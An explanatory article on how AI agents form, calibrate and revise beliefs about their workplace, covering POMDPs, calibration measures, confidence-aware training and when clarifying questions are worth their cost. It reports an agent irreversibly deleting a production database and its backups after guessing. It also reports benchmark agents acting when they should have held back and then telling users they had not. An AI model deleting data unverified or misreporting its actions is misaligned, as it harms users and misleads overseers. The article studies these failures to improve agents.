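# AI agents that hold revisable beliefs about their workplace and learn from human correction

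## What an agent has to believe about the place it works in

An AI agent is a system, today usually a language model connected to software tools, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Companies use agents to write code, answer questions about data and clean up old systems. A new agent lacks most of what its human colleagues know about the organisational setting, meaning the goals, conventions, permissions, people and history of the place where it works. For example, it may not know which rules people really follow, who decides, or what a vague request means in that office. It cannot wait until it knows all this, so it has to act on a provisional model, a set of beliefs about its setting that it holds with varying confidence and can revise. Much of the revising depends on correction, meaning feedback in which a person says or shows that a belief or an action was wrong.

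The head of a company's data team might write to an AI agent on the team, "Delete the customer tables that nobody uses." (A table is a named set of records in a database.) A colleague with five years on the team would fill in the missing details without noticing, but the agent has to find them out, ask about them, or assume them.

| | What the agent needs to believe | Where it could look | What may exist only in someone's head |
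|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Whether the point is to save storage, reduce privacy risk or tidy the catalogue | The ticket, the storage budget | The head of the team would be just as happy with an archive |
| Conventions | What "unused" and "customer table" mean here | Read logs, the naming guide | Everyone treats tables marked "tmp" as disposable, except finance |
| Permissions | Whether it may delete, and on whose word | Access settings | The settings allow it, but nobody deletes without asking the owner |
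| People | Who owns each table and who would miss it | The "owner" field | The listed owner left in spring |
| History | Why the table exists and what happened last time | Code, incident reports | Someone deleted it once before, and the auditors complained |

Establishing that nobody uses a type of data takes more than reading a log, as Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) shows. Meta's clean-up system searches the company's code for references to the data and counts how often live services read it, leaving out reads by backup software. If neither check finds any use, the system notifies the responsible team, waits, blocks all reads and writes for a further period, and then deletes the data, even if the team never replies. Engineers sometimes find that data the system had classed as unused was in use. Meta calls such cases rare, and the blocking period is there to catch them while the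 data still exists.

An agent that skips these steps can do damage quickly. In 2026 a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 misread a routine task and deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours. The agent later explained, in words Tom's Guide used as a headline, *'I guessed instead of verifying'*. A model's account of its reasons is weak evidence about what happened inside it, but the phrase fairly describes an assumption, which is a belief that an agent acts on without checking it.

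### What the agent can look up

In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) sort company knowledge by the question it answers. Historical knowledge covers what happened (the read log), semantic knowledge what things are (what counts as a customer table), and predictive knowledge what will probably happen (which reports break if the table is deleted). Normative knowledge covers what one may and may not do, and procedural knowledge how to do it. They argue that industry has put too much effort into the historical and procedural kinds and neglected the semantic and normative ones. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, from a position paper based on two manufacturing cases. It still fits the deletion request fairly well, because the agent can get the read log with one query, but the rule about asking the owner may not be written down.

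A well-equipped agent can look up a great deal. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that answers employees' questions about OpenAI's own data, which is held on a platform with 70,000 datasets and more than 3,500 internal users. The agent draws on past queries, descriptions by experts, the code that produces each table, company messages and documents, saved corrections and, where its stored information is missing or stale, live queries to the database. The code was especially useful because it shows what a table leaves out, which the column names do not. When asked why use of one feature had dipped in December, the agent used documents to trace the dip to a logging fault that began in November. But it could not work out everything from these sources. To filter for one particular experiment, it had to match a specific string of text, and it got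 this right only once the string was in its memory.

*A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) says companies rarely write down their informal rules, how they handle exceptions, or the judgement their people have built up over years. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people can do but cannot readily state, and *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) treats getting it into a usable form as an open problem. *Hivemind* (2026) follows Harry Collins in dividing tacit knowledge into somatic (bodily skill), collective (held by the group as a whole) and relational (the context that sits in one person's practice and exchanges with others). It argues that an AI system's notes on people's work can begin to capture only the relational kind.

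Most of the knowledge the deletion agent lacks looks relational. Somebody knows about the auditors and could say so in one sentence, so asking is worth considering. But that person may not think to mention them until the table has been deleted, so questions alone will not be enough.

### A belief as a probability

The standard mathematics for acting on partial knowledge is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought from operations research into AI. It has six parts:

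- a set of states $S$ that the world could be in;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$;
- a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a set of observations $\Omega$;
- an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

The agent never sees the state itself. It sees observations, such as the result of a log query, and it keeps a belief state $b$, which gives every possible state a probability. After each action and observation it computes a new one:

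$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for what the action changed. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to states that made the observation likely, and the denominator rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the action yields an observation without changing the world, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule, in which the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the observation.

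Suppose the agent starts out 75% sure that a certain table is unused. The one alternative it considers is an audit that reads the table once every 90 days. It queries the log and finds no reads in the last 60 days. If the table is unused, that result was certain. If the audit exists, and the agent has no idea when it last ran, a 60-day window has two chances in three of catching the read and one in three of missing it. So:

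$$P(\text{unused} \mid \text{no reads}) = \frac{0.75 \times 1}{0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.90$$

The odds were 3 to 1 and are now 9 to 1, because the silence was three times as likely under the favored hypothesis as under the other.

The agent's 90% confidence depends heavily on which alternative it considered. If it had considered a yearly audit, 60 quiet days would have had a probability of about 0.84 under that hypothesis, and its confidence would have risen only to 78%. A use that fits neither hypothesis, such as lawyers needing the table only when a customer sues, gets zero probability however long the log is. In Kaelbling and colleagues' framework, the belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that no further detail of the past would improve the agent's decisions, but they assume a complete and correct model of how the world works, which no company gives its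 agent.

In a POMDP, a policy assigns an action to each belief state. The framework doesn't separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most do some of both. Querying the log, writing to the owner and deleting the table all have downsides, and all may teach the agent something. Meta's blocking period does both, since it changes the world slightly and reversibly, and anyone who still needs the data will complain. Whether 90% is enough to delete depends on how bad it would be to be wrong and on the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before.

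### Where a language model's beliefs sit

A language-model agent seldom keeps anything like $b$. In the usual design, as *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes it, the model works from a growing text log of its actions and observations and has no sufficient statistic of that history. The agent holds its beliefs in three places, which *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes in its survey of memory.

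A model's weights are numbers set during training. They encode general expectations, for instance that a table marked "tmp" is disposable. They stop changing when training ends, and retraining is expensive and can damage other knowledge. *Learning to Remember* (2026) calls this kind of memory less transparent and harder to edit safely. Some researchers train an individual user's facts into weights. *Route to Remember* (2026) found that a model with such a memory forgets facts as they age and cannot detect when a fact was never recorded, which is a problem for an agent that should recognize what it does not know.

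The context is the text the model can read while it works, such as the request, the log query and the conversation so far. Anyone with access can read it, and the model can use a correction typed into it immediately. But long contexts take a lot of compute to process, and models tend to use information from the middle of them less reliably. The correction is also missing from the next session unless something saves it.

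Stored notes are kept in files or a database outside the model, and the agent retrieves them when they seem relevant. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes text memory as visible and editable. A person can open the note that says "finance reads this table every quarter", see who wrote it and change it. The weak point is retrieval, which can miss the right note or bring up irrelevant ones.

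A developer can also make the agent write down its beliefs. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, had forecasting agents record a probability, a confidence level, the evidence for and against, and a list of open questions, and revise them all at every step. The model writes each new version of the record itself, without applying Bayes' rule. On about 400 forecasting questions, the record raised accuracy by 3.0 points on a 100-point scale for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, and made no clear difference for GPT-5.4. Writing beliefs down therefore seems to help some models, though Murphy could not determine why. Murphy also tried a more explicitly Bayesian procedure in which the model estimated the likelihoods, but it was less accurate, because better arithmetic does not make up for poor estimates of the inputs.

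An agent's stated belief may not match what the model has worked out internally. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models play games with hidden information, such as a variant of poker. They trained simple classifiers to read the hidden facts off the models' internal activity. For four of the five facts tested, the classifiers were more accurate than the models' own answers to a direct question. The models also made poor use of the information. Acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised their payoffs in about 95% of games. These were fairly small models, and they may not rely on all the information a classifier can extract. But *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in simple grid worlds, where some failures came from turning information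 into action rather than from missing information, so an agent that writes "90% unused, ask the owner" might still delete the table.

### From a belief to a stored correction

The data-team agent works in a cycle. It believes that a table is unused and puts its confidence at 90%, a figure that is useful only if the agent is right in about nine of ten such cases (a property called calibration). It then asks or acts. Suppose it asks, and the table's owner corrects it, saying that an audit reads the table every quarter. The agent drops its belief and stores the correction, ideally with the owner's name and the date. It may also store a broader lesson, that 60 days without activity prove little about anything finance uses. It starts the next request with these updated beliefs.

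OpenAI's data agent already does most of this. It asks when a request is unclear, and when a user corrects it, it offers to save the correction for that user or for everyone. If nobody answers, it uses a default, such as the last seven or 30 days for a question about growth. That is sensible for an agent that answers questions, because a wrong date range can be fixed with one more query, but it would be too risky for an agent that deletes tables. Marx and colleagues propose that a system which detects a "grounding gap", a mismatch between the problem and the system's knowledge, should reduce its authority and request the specific knowledge it lacks.

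Roboticists had built much of this cycle before language-model agents existed. *Self-Understanding & Self-Extension* (Wyatt, Aydemir and colleagues, 2010) described two robots that represented gaps in their own knowledge. One of them, Dora, mapped offices, marking unexplored space with placeholders and tracking which rooms it could not yet classify. Its planner had a variable for whether a value was known, so finding out a room's type could be a goal, which Dora pursued by looking for bookshelves or milk cartons.

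George learned the colours and shapes of objects on a table from a human tutor. It also kept an "unknown" class for colours it hadn't learned. When that class explained an object best, George asked an open question, such as "Which colour is this?" When a known colour fitted, but not well, it asked a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this green?" If the tutor said the object was blue, George strengthened its model of blue and weakened its model of green. The deletion agent could ask both kinds of question about a data table ("What is this table for?" and "Does the quarterly audit still read this?"). It could certainly use the unknown class, which would have left some probability for uses it didn't know about, such as the lawyers'. George's designers made the prior probability of the unknown class shrink as observations accumulated. This is reasonable for the colours of objects, but less so in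 a company, where somebody can find a new use for an old data table at any time.

Wyatt and colleagues also compared two ways of teaching a robot in simulation, using 400 training images and 100 test images. In one, a tutor volunteered every label. In the other, the robot asked only when unsure, which took much less of the tutor's effort because the robot asked fewer questions as it learned. But it also recognised objects less well, since mistakes it did not ask about affected what it learned next. The researchers recommended that the tutor provide every label at the start and that the robot switch to asking questions once its models are reliable. They acknowledged that both their robots learned within well-defined limits. George already had the visual features it needed, and Dora was designed on the assumption that placeholders would turn into places.

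## How well an agent's confidence matches its accuracy

Calibration is the match between an agent's confidence and its accuracy, and it can only be measured over many judgements. The data-team agent was 90% sure that nobody used one table, but checking that table can't show whether 90% was the right confidence, because either result is compatible with it. If the agent holds many beliefs with 90% confidence and fewer than 90% of them turn out to be true, it is overconfident.

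The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts $N$ beliefs into bins $B_m$ by confidence (ten bins is typical), takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of beliefs that were true, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score works belief by belief. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $q_i$ and the outcome $a_i$, which is 1 if the belief was true and 0 if it was false:

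$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(q_i - a_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Suppose the agent holds ten beliefs with 90% confidence and seven are true. The ECE is 0.20, and the Brier score is $(7 \times 0.1^2 + 3 \times 0.9^2)/10 = 0.25$. If the agent had stated 70%, the ECE would have been zero and the Brier score $(7 \times 0.3^2 + 3 \times 0.7^2)/10 = 0.21$. In general, if a belief is true with probability $p$ and the agent states $q$, the expected Brier score is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is lowest when $q = p$. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent can't expect to improve its score by misreporting its confidence.

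The remaining 0.21 is due to the agent not knowing which three beliefs are false. An agent that assigns 70% confidence to its belief about each of the ten tables is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which tables to delete. Researchers measure how well confidence separates true beliefs from false ones with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true belief received more confidence than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Because the AUROC depends only on how the agent ranks its beliefs by confidence, an agent can score well while being very overconfident.

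### Getting a number out of a language model

Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's plots of these probabilities for GPT-4. They matched accuracy well after the first stage of training and noticeably less well after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards.

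Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because the probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its claim. Token probabilities can also be misleading when a model reasons before answering. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) averaged the probabilities of the answer tokens on a question-answering test and got an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36. The model had usually settled on its answer while reasoning, so the answer tokens had probabilities close to 1 whether or not the answer was right. The probabilities still ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72. Many commercial models do not give users these probabilities.

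Asking the model to state its confidence works with any model and takes little extra computation. The stated confidence tends to be too high, by an amount that can depend on the language. On a knowledge test in several African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, while in English the two methods were about equally good. A company that has checked its agent's confidence in English therefore can't assume the result holds for offices that work in other languages.

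A developer can also ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, ideally treating different wordings of the same claim as agreement. Eight samples cost about eight times as much as one. Agreement also measures consistency, not truth. A model that learned in training that tables marked "tmp" are disposable may give that answer all eight times and be wrong each time about finance's tables.

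In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods on long research tasks, using five open-weight models. Confidence stated at the final step did best overall, with an average AUROC of 0.85. It generally beat agreement across eight runs, a method they tested on two of the models. So stated confidence can be a good guide to which answers are right even when the number itself is too high. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) treats stated confidence as one noisy observation to combine with other evidence, which seems about right.

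### Why training rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace much of the overconfidence to how developers grade models. They start with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the resulting model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

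Such a model could still learn to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. They usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, which is better than the zero for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way, including SWE-bench, a standard test for coding agents. The tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know".

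They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At $t = 0.5$ a mistake costs one point, and at $t = 0.9$ it costs nine. If a wrong deletion were nine times as bad as a right one is good, the agent that is 90% sure its table is unused would have no reason to prefer deleting to holding back.

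The point about grading is simple arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues also claim that grading is why overconfidence survives training, but they did not test this by changing the grading and retraining a model. Their analysis also leaves out errors that depend on context missing from the prompt, such as when someone asks about phones but means landlines. Many of the data-team agent's likely mistakes are of that kind.

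Damani and colleagues did change the reward. In their method, the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and receives

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81, whereas a wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01. One might worry that the model would learn to give answers that are sure to be wrong and state 0%, which is perfect calibration of a useless sort. A reward for calibration alone would allow this. Here, a model that reports its true chance of success $p$ expects $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the likeliest answer is always the best one to give.

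They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open-weight model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to create uncertainty. After ordinary training with a reward for correct answers only, the model got 63.0% right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. That error equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model reported nearly 100% confidence every time. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the ECE was 0.03. On mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy.

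Results on unfamiliar material matter more for an agent in a new workplace. Across six datasets it had not trained on, the HotpotQA model had an average ECE of 0.40 before any of this training. Ordinary training raised that to 0.46, while training with the new reward instead lowered it to 0.21. An average gap of 21 points is still large, and the model sometimes put high confidence on several answers that contradicted one another. A separate model trained only to judge the answers reached 0.24, but this requires running two models. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty helped much less, with an ECE of 0.39.

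*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a practical limit of the method. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels that a model produces, and a model that starts out stating nearly the same figure every time rarely tries others. The proposed fix is to train it on suitable examples of stated confidence first. Damani and colleagues' reward also makes it worthwhile to answer every question, since $p^2$ is never negative. The reward trains a model to report doubt but does not specify how anyone should respond to it.

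### Confidence over a long task

Cleaning up a database involves many assumptions, such as what "customer" means, whether the read log is complete, and whether the listed owner still works there. If an agent makes ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten hold is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so the agent should be much less confident in the whole cleanup than in any single assumption.

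Assumptions are seldom independent, though. If ten assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, rest on the same read log, they may all be true or all be false together, and the chance that all are true is 95%. If no two ever fail together, that chance is 50%. The agent is perfectly calibrated about each step in both cases, so good calibration at each step does not determine how much to trust the finished task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point formally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. In runs of up to 50 steps with four models, they found that errors at different steps were linked. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late, so they recommend measuring calibration separately at several points in a run.

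Combining an agent's stated confidences into one score can mislead in another way. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, multiplied them together and adjusted for the number of steps. On a set of simulated household tasks, the score separated successes from failures very well, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96. But random numbers in place of the confidences did about as well, because failed tasks took more steps and the score mostly reflected task length.

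The gap between coding agents' confidence and their accuracy can be large on real work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks that typically required changes to several files. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success at three points during the work and again once it could inspect the finished code.

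| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate at 25% of the work | At 50% | At 75% | On the finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the decline is weak evidence that the agents were growing aware of trouble. On finished code, the AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.58, barely better than chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer.

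Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The GPT model improved simply because its confidence was lower overall. Rescaling its original estimates to fit the actual results brought the ECE down to 0.01, but the model was so poor at telling good code from bad that the rescaled estimates must mostly sit near 35%. For the other two models, confidence dropped more on failed tasks than on successful ones, which is more useful, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference. A similar change would be easy to try on the data team, where "Find anything that might still use this table" is probably a better instruction than "Confirm that this table is unused."

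Li and colleagues' research agents did much better at the end of a task, perhaps because a candidate answer to a research question can be checked against the clues in it. But halfway through, no confidence measure they tried averaged an AUROC above 0.60. The agents kept switching lines of search, so their early confidence often concerned one they later dropped. Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final confidence and starting again if it is low. This suits research, but an agent that deletes tables needs the warning before the last step.

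### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

A single confidence figure can also hide what the agent is unsure about. The data-team agent may be 99% sure that its delete command will work but have little idea which tables its boss meant. Matsnev had agents give separate scores at each step for their confidence that the next action would help and their uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty score ran from 0 (fully specified) through 0.5 (the user probably has a preference about at least one open choice) to 1 (critical details missing). At 0.5 or above, the agent had to ask for clarification.

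Matsnev tested this approach with five models on online shopping and simulated household tasks, and made half the requests underspecified by deleting details such as a product's colour or where to put a mug. Agents were scored by F1, which combines the share of their questions that were warranted with the share of underspecified tasks on which they asked a question. On the household tasks, the approach's average F1 was 73% higher than that of agents reporting a single confidence figure, and 36% higher than that of agents that also kept a record of their past confidence.

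The averages hide large differences between models. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked in 83% of the cases where it should have, compared with about 11% for GPT-5.1. Confidence also remained poorly calibrated, with ECEs for GPT-5.1 between 0.24 and 0.66 depending on the method and test. Average task success fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with the two-number prompt. Matsnev thinks the extra reporting uses up reasoning that the task needs, though a difference that small could have other causes. The tests also made clear requests ambiguous by deleting a detail, which leaves a tidier gap than the ones people leave by accident. Separating the two kinds of doubt is still useful because they call for different responses. An agent can ask a colleague what "customer tables" means, but it should run a test when it doubts that a command will work.

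### Whether doubt stops the agent

Good calibration prevents mistakes only if the agent holds back when its confidence is low. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests what agents do. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one change to the instruction, the data or the tools. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask. An agent scores only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero. The evaluation checks the log for actions that changed something and uses a language model to judge the final reply.

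The 17 models averaged 45.7%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%) scoring highest. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. Only Opus 4.7 was better at holding back than at acting. Models that were good at a task were no more likely to recognise when they shouldn't do it.

The models coped best when they lacked a necessary tool (67% of pairs) and worst when sources conflicted (28%). The deletion agent would face such a conflict if the read log showed no activity but an old incident report mentioned auditors. The models were not clearly more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to report. In 74% of the cases where a warning sign came up during the work and the agent failed to stop, the sign had already appeared in a tool's output. Some agents cancelled a flight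 before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, agents acted and then told the user they had not.

Language models generated the tasks, but human reviewers judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed. A more serious limitation is that the models tested are no longer the newest. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) later introduced 60 similar pairs, in which the same request is feasible in one environment and impossible in the other. GPT-6-Astra got both halves right in 70.0% of pairs, and the cheaper GPT-5.6-Luna did so in 48.3%. These figures are not directly comparable with AgentAbstain's because the tasks differ.

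Luo and colleagues then improved the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. They repeatedly diagnosed its failures, revised it, and generated new tasks aimed at its weaknesses. With the improved harness, GPT-5.6-Luna also reached 70.0%. It stopped more often when a task was impossible (83.3%, up from 61.7%) and completed more of the feasible tasks. Nineteen other models using the same harness improved at stopping by an average of 15.3 percentage points. A company that can't retrain its agent's model can still substantially change when the agent stops by revising the harness.

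The best way to get an agent to decline questions that its search tool cannot answer may depend on the model. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, declined 24.4% of such questions at first, 32.3% with an added instruction in the prompt, and 83.7% when the tool refused outright. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which are more capable, declined 1.4% at first, 17.3% with the instruction, and 3.2% when the tool refused.

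## When a question is worth its cost

Holding back has a price too, because a question takes up a colleague's time and delays the work. Decision theorists worked out in the 1960s how to tell whether the price is worth paying, by comparing it with the value of information (the expected gain from knowing more before deciding). When the agent would learn the truth for certain, that value is called the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

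$$\text{EVPI} = \sum_{s} b(s)\,\max_{a} U(a,s) \;-\; \max_{a} \sum_{s} b(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Here $b(s)$ is the agent's probability for state $s$, and $U(a,s)$ is how good action $a$ is in that state. In the first term, the agent picks the best action after learning the state, while in the second it picks one action without knowing the state.

Suppose the data-team agent is 90% sure that a table is unused. Deleting the table gains the company 10 units if it is unused and loses 400 if it is in use. Leaving it alone gains nothing. Asking the owner costs 5 units, and we assume for now that the owner always knows the answer.

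| | Table is unused (90%) | Table is used (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | −400 | −31 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then decide | 10 − 5 | 0 − 5 | 4 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should leave the table alone, which is worth 0. If it knew the truth, it would gain 10 in 90% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of 9. The EVPI is therefore 9 − 0 = 9. Subtracting the 5 for asking leaves 4, so the agent should ask.

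Now suppose the agent is 99% sure that deleting the table is safe, when it should be only 90% sure. It calculates that deleting is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 400 = 5.9 and that knowing the truth would be worth 9.9. Its overconfidence makes the answer seem worth only 4, which is less than the cost of asking, so it deletes the table. At 90%, deleting is actually worth −31, which is 35 less than asking.

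With these payoffs, asking is the best choice when the agent's confidence is between 50% and 98.75%. Below 50%, the answer would allow a deletion too rarely to justify asking, and above 98.75%, asking would remove too little risk. Near the top of that range, a few percentage points of overconfidence can lead the agent to delete without asking.

Real owners forget things, so suppose this one always recognises an unused table but mistakes one used table in five for an unused one. The agent would then delete a used table 2% of the time, and the answer would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 400 = 1, which is too little to justify the question. It would be worth asking only if the owner made that mistake with fewer than one used table in ten. The EVPI is therefore an upper limit on what a real answer is worth. The lower limit, before subtracting the cost of asking, is zero, because the agent can always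 ignore the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and chooses the best action each time. An agent that would do the same thing whatever the answer gains nothing by asking.

### Informative questions and useful ones

Many methods choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the possibilities have probabilities $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

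$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a belief held at 90% has 0.47 bits. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it.

Suppose the agent also doesn't know which of four teams created the table, and considers them equally likely. Asking "Which team created this?" would gain 2 bits, while asking "Does anyone still use this?" would gain 0.47. But if who created the table is unrelated to whether anyone uses it, the first answer can't change what the agent does, so it is worth nothing, while the second is worth 9. Information gain also doesn't depend on the stakes. If a backup reduced the loss from a wrong deletion to 1, the second question would still gain 0.47 bits, but its answer would be worth only 0.1.

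Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested how much this matters by building two versions of one agent, one that maximised the value of information and one that maximised information gain. Both answered ambiguous questions from simulated users and took the cost of messages into account. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, the first version's best score was 0.55 out of 1, with 5.6 questions per conversation. The second version's best score was 0.54 with about as many questions, and with larger word budgets it asked up to nine without scoring higher. With GPT-5.4-mini, the scores were again close, but methods based on reducing uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In these tests, considering value mainly reduced the number of questions and did little to improve the answers.

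The value-based agent also adapted when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, by relying on those corrections. It needed 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation, compared with 6.9 for the other version, at almost the same accuracy. This is sensible when mistakes are easy to correct, but after a deletion, a correction may come too late.

### Estimating the value of a question

The deletion example gave every probability and payoff. A language-model agent has to estimate them. Before asking a question, it also has to estimate how people might answer.

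Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, were early to apply EVPI to clarifying questions. They give the example of someone who asks an online forum for help with settings on Ubuntu, an operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good reply. Asking about the make of the person's wifi card would produce a useless answer, and asking whether they run one exact version on one type of processor would probably just produce a "no". Rao and Daumé scored each candidate question $q$ about a post $p$ by

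$$\text{EVPI}(q \mid p) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid p, q)\, U(p + a)$$

where $P$ is the probability of answer $a$ and $U$ measures how complete the post would be with that answer added. The formula leaves out the value of acting without asking. That makes no difference to the ranking, since it is the same for every question, but it means the score can't show whether to ask at all.

They collected 77,097 posts from three technical forums, each with a question that someone had asked and the reply. For a new post, their system found the ten most similar posts in the collection and used their questions and replies as candidates. Two neural networks estimated the probabilities and the usefulness. For 27.7% of 500 posts, the system's first choice was a question that at least one of two experts had called the best. The figure was 25.2% for a similar network without the EVPI calculation and 17.5% for random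 choice. When the researchers removed the original question from the candidates, the system's advantage over other neural networks was no longer statistically significant. The experts seldom agreed on the best question, though they agreed much more on which ones were reasonable.

Current language models can make these estimates without special training. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it predicts how the user would reply in each case and how each reply would change the probabilities. The agent then estimates how good its best action would be after each reply, averages these values, and subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of asking. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is above zero.

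Dong and colleagues tried this on a guessing game in which identifying an animal was worth 1 and diagnosing a disease was worth 10. At the same cost per question, the agent kept asking about diseases for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cost of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best of the simpler strategies they had tuned. But at a cost of 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. An agent that accurately estimated the value of answers should not, on average, score below 0, so this one probably overestimated it. The models' probabilities were also less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

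### Training a model to ask only useful questions

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, the clarifier, to decide when another agent should ask a question. They used τ-Bench, a simulation in which an agent serves customers of a shop or an airline. Training works as follows:

1. The agent uses a tool, such as an order search, and sees the result.
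2. The clarifier reads the history and either writes one question or declines to ask. Its instructions forbid questions about data that the tools can retrieve.
3. A language model playing the customer answers.
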